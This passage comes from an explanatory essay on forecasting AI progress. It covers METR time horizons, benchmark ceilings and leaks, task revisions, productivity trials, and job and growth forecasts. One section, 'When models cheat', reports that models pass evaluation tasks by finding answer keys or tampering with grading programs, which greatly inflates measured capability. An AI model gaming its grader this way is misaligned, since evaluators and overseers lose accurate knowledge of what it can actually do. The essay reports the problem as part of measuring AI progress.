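Both extreme paths are deliberately simple. Whitfill and colleagues expect growth in compute to slow only from about 2028, so if their projection is right, the slowing path starts too early. The compounding path assumes that a doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic will happen again every year. A forecaster who expects neither path could assume constant growth for the next 12 months, but at 24 months, possible compounding puts the upper end of the range much farther from the middle than the lower end is.

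## Forecasts when the tests of capability change

Even a forecaster who understands the causes of progress needs a test to check the forecast against, and few AI tests stay useful for long. Models reach the top score, questions leak into training data, or the designers issue a new version. Any of these can look like a change in the pace of progress.

### Ceilings and leaks

Suppose ability rises by one unit every year and scores follow a logistic curve, as Ho and colleagues assume for their capability index. The best model starts four units below the test's difficulty and scores 2%. Over the next four years the best score rises to 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%, and over the four years after that to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Progress measured by scores speeds up and then nearly stops, although ability rises at the same pace throughout.

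MMLU, a test of general knowledge from 2020, was close to its ceiling within about four years. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 when the test came out, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. A straight line through the first two scores would have passed 100% in 2024, but the ceiling is about 93% because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The best models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so the differences between them could be noise. The best model scored 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, one of MMLU's successors, when that test came out in early 2025. Someone who switched from MMLU to the new test that year would have seen the best score fall by more than 70 points without any change in the models.

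Leaked questions raise scores without raising ability. If a fifth of a test's questions have leaked, a model that could solve half of the test unaided might score 60%. A forecaster may mistake the extra ten points for faster progress, and when the designers replace the leaked questions, the same model drops back to 50%. Training can also inflate scores without any leak. METR's January 2026 list of the limitations of its time horizons points out that companies can train models on any kind of task that software can grade. This makes it hard to design gradable tasks that don't overstate how well models do in the real world.

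METR's time horizon has no top score, so saturation makes the estimate more uncertain. Once a model solves many of the longest tasks, few unsolved tasks are left to limit the estimate from above. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. If time horizons double every four months, that change equals two to three months of apparent progress.

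METR acknowledged in March 2026 that choices in the analysis also matter more as models solve more of the tasks in the suite. It described a correction to its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons more than earlier models', which reduced the measured growth rate.

### Forecasts that outlive their tests

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and changed the tasks in January 2026 and again that November. Its best-known forecast was that AI would complete month-long tasks in about 2030, well after both changes. The longest tasks in the January 2026 suite take people about 30 hours, so that suite could not have confirmed the forecast. Longer tasks are expensive to add. Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to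 quit their jobs to take part.

The test behind a forecast can change before the forecast comes due, even when that is less than a year away. On 14 January, Cotra made her forecast for the end of 2026, starting from five hours on METR's original tasks. METR revised the tasks about two weeks later, and changed them again about six weeks before the forecast came due. Anyone scoring her forecast of 24 hours therefore has to decide what that length on the original tasks corresponds to on the later ones.

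Costa's audit of the public evidence on AI progress, whose data end on 12 August 2026, helps with the first of those changes. Each doubling on the original tasks becomes 1.206 doublings on the January ones, by Costa's estimate from seven systems, so

new doubling time = old doubling time ÷ 1.206

Adjusting for the change of tasks shortens METR's original doubling times from 165 to 137 days for the trend since 2023, and from 109 to 90 days for the trend since 2024. These are very close to the revised estimates of 131 and 89 days, so the change of tasks can explain nearly all of the difference without any faster progress by the models. The calculation can't show which set of tasks gives the more accurate growth rate.

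The effect on an extrapolation grows with lead time. If time horizons double every 165 days on the original scale, they grow 22-fold in two years. The same progress would be 40-fold on the revised scale (23-fold to 71-fold across the 95% confidence interval for the slope). If a forecaster joins the old series to the new one by aligning them at a single model, the jump in level disappears but the growth rate still changes at the join, which can easily be mistaken for a structural break.

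Applying the slope to Cotra's forecast, starting from five hours on both scales, raises the median from 24 hours to about 33 and the 80th percentile from 40 hours to about 61. This assumes the relationship holds for time horizons much longer than those of the seven systems.

### A thin public record

Seven systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely. With a standard error of about 0.07, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) only if the slope is at least about 0.25 away from 1. To detect a difference of 0.10 with the same power, the standard error would have to be about 0.035. Halving a standard error takes roughly four times as much data, and Costa's full calculation gives 31 systems measured on both versions. The corresponding number for the step from MMLU to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, is 23.

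These numbers apply if the extra systems are as closely spaced as the present ones. A few models ranging from very weak to very strong would determine the slope better than the same number of similar models. Costa's method also treats the old scores as exact. Measurement error in them usually makes the estimated slope too flat, so the true slope could be above 1.206.

The choice of scale can matter as much as the number of systems. For six models tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores is 1.31 in percentage points but 0.98 in log-odds, a scale on which a given step is worth fewer percentage points near 0% or 100%. An analyst using percentage points would conclude that MMLU-Pro widens the differences between models, while one using log-odds would conclude that it mostly lowers their scores by a similar amount.

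Costa set out to forecast capability milestones, but the evidence couldn't support the analysis, so Costa audited the evidence instead. The audit covers 62 selected systems. It has training compute for 43 of them and METR time horizons for 26, but both for only seven. None of the 35 systems with openly published weights has a METR time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems have no compute estimate. Those 19 include every closed system in the sample from 2026, so these data can't show whether the link between compute and time horizons has changed during the recent speed-up.

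METR's time horizons also supply 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results, or 73%. By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to fewer than two equally large independent sources. If METR's tasks favour some kind of model, most of these results will be biased in the same way. But Costa chose the systems partly for an analysis of compute and capability, so METR's share of all published evidence on AI could be quite different.

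### How reference tasks keep a series comparable

Test designers can change a test and still compare new scores with old ones if they keep some of the old tasks as a fixed reference. Exam boards use similar methods to compare results between years.

Suppose a model solves 73% of the reference tasks and 27% of a set of new ones. On a logistic scale, the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty of the reference tasks and one unit below that of the new ones, so the new tasks are two units harder. If a later model solves half of the new tasks, it is one unit more capable than the first, even if it never attempts the reference tasks.

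The method depends on the reference tasks keeping their difficulty. If their answers leak, the first model looks too strong on them. The new tasks then look too hard, and every later model looks too capable. Designers can check whether one reference task has become easier relative to the others, but they will miss a leak that affects all of them equally.

Reference tasks also stop distinguishing between models once every model solves them, so designers have to replace them gradually, with each new set overlapping the last. Small errors in the links between sets then accumulate. If each link's slope is uncertain by 7%, the slope across a chain of four independent links is uncertain by about 14%.

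METR's January revision left roughly 100 of its 170 original tasks unchanged. That is plenty of overlap for comparing scores between the two versions, but the easiest tasks take people only seconds and no longer separate the leading models. Retesting old models on the new tasks also makes the scores comparable, for as long as companies keep those models available. METR did not retest models from before 2023, so its long-run trend combines results from both versions of the test.

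### What survives a reanalysis

Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes by letting difficulty for AI rise unevenly with human time. They give the probability p that AI system j completes a task that takes people time t as

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = α_j − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α_j is the system's ability, β is a positive constant, and f is a spline, a flexible curve that rises as it converts human time into difficulty for AI. In METR's method, f is a straight line. A fuller version uses item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. It gives each task its own difficulty and allows for related tasks being hard or easy together.

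Both models were tested by leaving out whole families of related tasks and predicting the results on them. Both were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for AI systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the curve is nearly flat. For the strongest systems, all the versions gave nearly the same results.

The equation also shows how the choice of tasks can change a trend. At the 50% time horizon, H, the left side is zero, so f(log₂ H) equals α_j/β. If f′ is the slope of f at that point, then

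doublings per year = yearly growth of α/β ÷ f′

If ability keeps growing steadily, a doubling time of four months falls to two months when the curve f becomes half as steep and rises to eight when it becomes twice as steep. No one has measured f for tasks longer than about 30 hours.

They also found that their rescaled ability estimates match METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996), more closely than their own time-horizon estimates do. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. Its steady growth is still useful for forecasting, but inferring "AI will complete month-long tasks" from "this trend will continue" depends on a part of f that nobody has observed.

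In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 check, the doubling time also held up much better than the levels. METR's list of limitations describes several choices that affect the levels. METR takes the geometric mean of successful human completion times, and the ordinary average would be about 25% longer. It also ignores failed attempts. Treating each one as evidence that the task takes longer than the person spent on it would lengthen the times further. If such choices change every task's time by a similar factor, they don't affect the doubling time.

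An error confined to the longest tasks would be more serious. For most of those tasks, the time a human would need has been estimated, not measured. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if the estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Time horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks. If both kinds doubled every four months, computer use would be roughly two years behind. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He quotes METR's own account of how its tasks differ from real ones: software scores them automatically, they involve no other agents, and few have limited resources or penalties for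 mistakes. Naam adds that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks, even in computer science. These objections are strong reasons not to read a time horizon as a measure of real work, but they matter less for the growth rate unless the gap between test tasks and real work is widening.

### Half the time, or nearly always

When METR added Claude Mythos to its chart in May 2026, some commentators said the model had broken the chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this was true only at a 50% success rate, which he considers a low bar for a technology whose main problem is reliability. At a required rate of 80% or 95%, the same tasks would still leave plenty of room to measure improvement.

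Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 14 months after the 50% horizon does. Requiring a higher success rate therefore delays the forecast date but does not necessarily change the growth rate.

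METR's 80% figures, however, are less reliable than they look. METR fits a single two-parameter curve to each model's results, so the 80% time horizon isn't a separate measurement. Better results on very hard tasks can lower it. The full title of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes the 80% figures as an order of magnitude off.

The present tasks can't measure time horizons at higher success rates. Extending the curve through Opus 4.5's two values gives a time horizon of about two minutes at 95% and seven seconds at 99%, but these figures depend heavily on the curve's assumed shape. METR says a usable 99% figure would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, while its whole suite has 228. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be well under 1%. If 2% were impossible to solve, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon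 would come out as zero. So Marcus is right that there are no data on very high reliability, and METR can't get them by reanalysing its existing results.

He also argues that few exponential processes continue indefinitely, and compares extrapolating them to expecting a baby to keep doubling in weight every few months. This is a good reason to doubt very long extrapolations, but it doesn't show when growth will slow.

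### When models cheat

A model can pass a task by cheating, for example by finding the answer key or tampering with the grading program. Evaluators then have to decide how to count the attempt. METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The estimate is lower when cheating counts as failure than when it counts as success.

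The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a year and a half of progress. A forecaster could predict the model's abilities perfectly and still miss by that much if they didn't specify how to count cheating.

Cheating can also distort the growth rate. If each new model cheats more often than the last, counting cheating as success makes progress look faster than it is. Counting it as failure makes progress look slower than it is, because some models that cheat could have solved the task honestly.

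### METR's November 2026 update

In November METR published results from its longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the same title that they are getting harder to measure.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that time horizons have continued to grow exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's earlier chart showed a doubling time of about four months. Over two years, time horizons would grow about 100-fold at the new rate and 64-fold at the old one.

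Progress may not have sped up. If the new tasks stretched the scale by 11%, steady progress would produce the same change from 4 months to 3.6. Costa found about twice that stretch in the previous revision, and he estimates that detecting a difference as small as 11% would take nearly 30 systems measured on both suites.

If "about a working week" means a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, Cotra's January forecast was too low. Without any conversion, 40 hours is her 80th percentile. Converted to the scale of the January revision, her median would be 33 hours and her 80th percentile 61, which would make 40 hours much less surprising. No one has published a conversion to the November tasks yet. On any of these scales, models would still be well short of the 100 hours she had come to expect by March.

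#### Tasks that need judgement

METR also tested models on work whose quality is hard to check automatically. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports, citing MIT Technology Review. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both kinds of judgement matter in AI research because researchers have to choose a direction long before they know whether it was right.

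Models may fall short on open-ended tasks partly because of how companies train them. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and said the shortfall didn't surprise him.

There is a similar gap in real research, although the tasks and setups differ. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October.

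These results are hard to extrapolate. A score of zero gives no growth rate, because the model could be close to producing a useful design or nowhere near it. The score is also imprecise, since a model that produced 30 independent designs, none of them useful, could still have a true success rate as high as about 10%. Forecasters will need several generations of models with scores above zero before they can fit a trend. Until then, they will have to forecast research judgement using growth rates from tasks that software can check.

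### Perplexity as a measure of progress

OpenAI has suggested a measure that doesn't need tasks at all. It published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to follow progress, Zvi reports in his newsletter. A base model is what a company has after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts:

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N]

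N is the number of tokens, the short pieces the model divides the text into, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Perplexity changes smoothly, requires no human testers and is the exponential of the training loss, which OpenAI extrapolated successfully for GPT-4. But it still has to be measured on a fixed text that stays out of the training data. It also depends on how a model divides the text into tokens. If two models give the same overall probability to a passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, a perplexity of 7.4 for the first means 12.2 for the second, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the log probability by the number of characters instead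 of tokens solves this problem.

It is harder to say what a lower perplexity means for capability. Perplexity doesn't reflect anything a company does to a model after the first stage of training, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index jumped when those models arrived and then grew faster, but the perplexity of their base models could have continued on its old trend.

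## Forecasts of AI's effects on research, work and the economy

People who use AI forecasts usually care about AI's effects, such as how many workers a company will need or how fast research will go. Time horizon and perplexity don't measure these effects directly. To predict jobs from capability, a forecaster also has to predict how often models succeed at real work, how much of that work people give them, how much output rises as a result and how employers respond.

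### How the errors combine

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much AI will raise a company's output. They estimate that AI can do half of the work, that staff will give it 40% of what it can do, that this will save 30% of the time on that work, and that half of the saved time will go into extra output. The forecast is then

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03

or 3% more output. Now suppose each of the four estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. In a product, errors add up on a logarithmic scale. If they are independent, n estimates that are each off by a factor f give a typical error of

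f^√n = 1.5^√4 = 2.25

The gain could then easily be 1.3% or 6.8% instead of 3%. If all four errors go in the same direction, the factor is 1.5⁴, or about 5, and the gain is 0.6% or 15%. Assuming that the errors are independent is often too optimistic. If a model is less reliable than expected, it can do less of the work, staff trust it with less, and they spend more of the saved time checking it.

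Forecasts of nearly complete automation are especially sensitive to small errors. If AI does a share a of a project s times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s)

If AI does its part instantly, work goes twice as fast when 50% of it is automated, 10 times as fast at 90%, and 20 times as fast at 95%. Overestimating the automated share by five points therefore changes the forecast speedup little when the true share is 50%, but doubles it when the true share is 90%.

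With jobs, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If workers become A times as productive and prices fall in proportion, employment changes by a factor of

A^(η−1)

where η measures how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose productivity rises by 10%. If η is 0.5, customers buy only a little more and about 5% of the jobs disappear. If η is 1.5, employment grows by about 5%. A forecaster could be right about capability, adoption and output and still predict losses where there will be gains.

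### Success on real research tasks

The most detailed data on how often models succeed at real work come from OpenAI, which reported in September 2026 how often its agents had succeeded at tasks its own researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would likely take a person and left out those with uncertain outcomes. In over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, a person had intervened at least once.

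In November OpenAI updated the figures.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In the October figures, doubling the length of the tasks lowers success from 46% to 35%. If doubling a model's capability would raise success on the longer tasks back to 46%, a forecast of twice the true capability would overestimate success on those tasks by a factor of only about 1.3.

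The success rate of OpenAI's agents depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them, and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they also succeeded at 72% of technical questions but only 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models.

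These differences make the trend hard to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose researchers asked only for monitoring and code for running models. If monitoring went from 20% to 50% of requests, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the models. Changes in tasks could also hide some of the improvement, since OpenAI's September report found that researchers were increasingly giving agents longer and higher-level tasks.

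Google published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but for only one period. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it finds that AI is automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

### How far benchmarks run ahead of real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to quantify the gap between benchmark trends and real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He compares these lengths with the 80% time horizons implied by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling. The implied horizons are about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as his estimates. The original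 AI 2027 scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. Such adjustments matter a lot at high success rates. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. The 80% time horizon for possible tasks would then be 2.8 times as long as the unadjusted one, on a curve as steep as OpenAI's October figures imply. Naam says the uncertainty in his adjustments doesn't change his overall conclusions much, and even another factor of 2.8 would leave a large gap.

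Much of the gap may come from the human completion times in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, since METR's testers had no background on the particular tasks. Naam cites an estimate that someone with the right expertise could be up to ten times as fast. If so, the remaining gaps would be about 4-fold at Google and 3-fold at OpenAI. Lee suggests that real work could be harder than a test because workplace tasks depend on other tasks and people, and the goal may change along the way.

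The human times in OpenAI's data are also only estimates, which makes the size of the gap more uncertain still.

#### Whether the gap is widening

Naam accepts that steady exponential growth would soon make up for a gap of this size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, performance on real work would be 20 months behind the benchmarks. His more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% time horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict.

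OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. The table's values come from fitting the kind of S-curve METR uses to each month's percentages for the two task lengths, assuming that typical tasks in each range were near its middle on a logarithmic scale.

| Time horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
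| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At 50% success, the time horizon doubled about every five months, not dramatically slower than on METR's chart. At 80% it hardly grew, as Naam found. But the 80% figures are far below the two-to-eight-hour range that the curve is based on. Rounding in the percentages alone means the March figure could be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes and the October figure from 12 to 21. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly a coincidence, since he adjusted OpenAI's figures and this calculation uses them unadjusted. Naam used more detailed data, but METR's trend predicts only about one doubling over the June–October period he compared.

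The gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on real work could plausibly widen. Epoch AI cautions that the recent speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, which are common in real research. If time horizons double every four months on benchmarks and every five months on real work, the ratio between them doubles every 20 months. A forecaster who assumed a constant delay between benchmarks and real work would then be too optimistic, and the error would grow with lead time.

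Hanania uses Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to answer the critic Mouthy Infidel, who had argued that trends in METR's time horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench suggest very short timelines. Hanania's answer is much stronger if the gap really is widening.

### From completed tasks to research progress

Each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than Epoch AI's public estimate of 14, so progress has not sped up nearly as much as agent use has grown. This is a weak test of the agents' value,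 because most of the period since August 2025 came before the increase in use and research can take months to improve a released model.

Research progress may not grow in proportion to the work agents do, because agents can't yet do every part of research. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents' work can also need a lot of correction even when it looks finished.

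Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of agents on whole research projects. The researchers gave the agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars of credits for using AI models. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions similar to those in the papers, but they couldn't tell when they had solved a problem well enough. The papers' authors rated the quality of the agents' work 2 out of 4 on one project and 1 out of 4 on the other. Two projects are too few to establish a success rate, but METR also found weak judgement in its newer, more open-ended tests.

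The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process and making faster progress. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify, which would limit overall speed even if AI did everything else. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

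METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is evidence on the other side. Narayanan's point about human work is compatible with this finding, because people could still be the main limit on research that goes twice as fast.

### A trial that surprised developers and experts

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps, even with tools that already exist. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tested this with 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task.

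| Prediction or result | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. A forecast of no effect would have been off by 19 percentage points, while the developers' forecast was off by 43 and the economists' by 58. With no effect as the baseline, the developers score about −1.3 on the skill scale used earlier, and the economists about −2.1.

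These errors had almost nothing to do with lead time, since the tools were already available when people made the forecasts. The economists expected tasks to take 0.61 times as long with AI as without it, but they took 1.19 times as long, nearly twice the forecast. Estimating time saved from capability can therefore add an error at least as large as the factor of 1.5 in the earlier example. But the programmers were experts working on code they knew very well, so the slowdown may not apply to others.

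The developers' estimates after the trial were nearly as wrong as their forecasts, which is a reason for caution about an OpenAI survey of 101 research staff. The staff said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to keep their agents for three months. Their answers show how much they value the agents, but don't measure how much the agents speed up research.

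In February 2026, METR reported the results of a repeat trial with more developers and newer tools. Returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these results unreliable because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most with tasks like these, so the true gain may have been larger. The original slowdown was therefore probably out of date within a year, and a forecaster who treated it as permanent would have underestimated AI's benefit, the opposite of the experts' mistake.

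#### More code, fewer releases

AI can speed up a task much more than it increases the final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Someone who assumed that releases would grow in proportion to coding activity would have predicted 2.8 times as many releases as without AI, more than twice the actual number.

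Both figures could be right. If coding was about 36% of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times as fast and leaving everything else unchanged would raise total output by 30%. Testing, reviewing and deciding what to build could make up the rest of the work. This is only one possible explanation, because more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding. Narayanan reports a similar pattern at companies where AI writes nearly all the code. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much users have benefited.

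### Two old forecasts about jobs

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They classified 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, with help from machine-learning researchers, then trained a statistical model on those 70 to estimate the risk for 702 occupations. The model's inputs were job requirements they thought would be hard to automate, such as social perception, originality and manual dexterity.

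Frey and Osborne estimated only what machines could technically do, not how many jobs employers would automate, but many people read their estimate as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. In 2023, American employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls than in 2013. The forecast's longer lead time runs until 2033, so part of it cannot be checked yet.

The ranking of occupations may have been more useful than the headline number. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), writing for the OECD, used a related measure of automation risk. Across 21 countries, employment in high-risk occupations still grew from 2012 to 2019, but by only 6%, compared with 18% in low-risk ones. Trade and changes in demand, rather than automation, may explain some of the difference.

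Even the estimate of technical risk depended on the method. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked at what individual workers did instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike, and found only 9% of jobs at high risk. Many people in supposedly automatable occupations also did work that was hard to automate. The two estimates differ by a factor of five, even before considering adoption or demand.

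The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made a narrower forecast in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. AI did become good at detecting many specific conditions in medical images, but radiologists are still needed. Mousa (2025), in the magazine *Works in Progress*, reports that American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025, and that radiologists' average income was 48% higher than in 2015.

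Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI had done this work instantly and everything else had stayed the same, each radiologist could have handled at most about 1.6 times as many cases. Hospitals might then have needed fewer radiologists, or cheaper and faster scans might have led doctors to order more scans. Hinton's employment forecast therefore depended on the rest of radiologists' work and on how hospitals and doctors would respond, as well as on AI's progress.

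### How much economists expect AI to add

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth show how much depends on the steps after capability. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimates that about 20% of work is exposed to AI, that automating 23% of that exposed work will be profitable within ten years, and that doing so will reduce its total cost by about 14%. With slightly more precise values, the productivity gain is

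0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel (2024) use the same framework in *AI and Growth* but take other values from the literature. Their median estimate is an extra 0.68 percentage points of productivity growth every year, about ten times Acemoglu's result.

Two other well-known forecasts come from economists at the bank Goldman Sachs (2023) and from the Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025), a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The table converts yearly growth into gains over ten years.

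| Forecast | Measure | Gain after about ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | American productivity | 0.66% |
| Penn Wharton | American productivity and GDP | 1.5% |
| Goldman Sachs | Global GDP | 7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | Productivity | 7% (0.7% to 13%) |

Differences between the measures explain only a small part of the spread. Aghion and Bunel's range alone covers a factor of about 18, almost as wide as the range of 0.6% to 15% in the earlier example where all four errors went in the same direction. All four forecasts came out before the more capable agents of 2026. Acemoglu deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI greatly speeds up science, an omission that would matter a lot if progress at AI companies kept accelerating.

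Adoption is hard to predict even when capability is known. In 2025 the median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected people to use generative AI during 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. That share doesn't determine how much time AI will save, because an hour of use can save anything from most of the hour to nothing. Companies also have to trust AI before they give it more work, and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's tests won't by itself persuade them.

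Even after a decade, forecasters may also struggle to tell from national productivity figures alone which economic forecast was right. Suppose yearly productivity growth normally varies by about one percentage point around its average, and an economist compares growth in the ten years before AI with growth in the ten years after. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.45 points. Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's median differ by 0.61 points a year, which is only about 1.4 standard errors.

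## How forecasters state their uncertainty

A range is more informative than a single figure if it accounts for the main ways the forecast could fail. Most ranges for AI progress come from models fitted to past data, and these models often leave out the chance that the trend will change.

### One trend or several

Suppose the longest time horizon is 16 hours and has been doubling every six months. Extending the trend gives 64 hours after one year and 1,024 after three. If the trend holds, the earlier illustrative values (shocks of half a doubling a year and six years of data) imply a 90% chance that the one-year outcome will be within 0.89 doublings of its forecast, and a 90% chance that the three-year outcome will be within 1.74 doublings of its forecast.

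Now suppose the forecaster is only 70% sure that the trend still holds. They give a 15% chance to a slowdown to one doubling a year and 15% to a speed-up to three, starting on the day of the forecast. The probability that the time horizon H ends up at or below some value h is then

P(H ≤ h) = 0.70 × P(H ≤ h if the trend holds) + 0.15 × P(H ≤ h if it slows) + 0.15 × P(H ≤ h if it speeds up)

The 90% range runs from the value of h where this equals 5% to the value where it equals 95%.

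| Lead time | 90% range from the trend alone | 90% range with a possible break | Chance that the first range contains the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35 to 118 hours | 26 to 157 hours | 76% |
| 3 years | 306 to 3,430 hours | 93 to 11,300 hours | 67% |

Allowing for a possible break in the trend raises the ratio between the top and bottom of the 90% range from 3.4 to 6 at one year, and from 11 to about 120 at three years. The 90% range from the trend alone has only a 67% chance of containing the outcome at three years, and this falls towards 63% at longer lead times, because almost every outcome after a break lies outside it. The forecasts with and without a possible break have the same median, so someone who sees only the medians can't tell them apart.

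The mixture's weakness is that the forecaster has to choose the chance of a break. Lowering that chance from 30% to 10% shrinks the three-year range to between 205 and 5,100 hours. The AI record is too short to show which figure is right, but others can see the forecaster's choice and replace it with their own.

### Three methods and three forecasters

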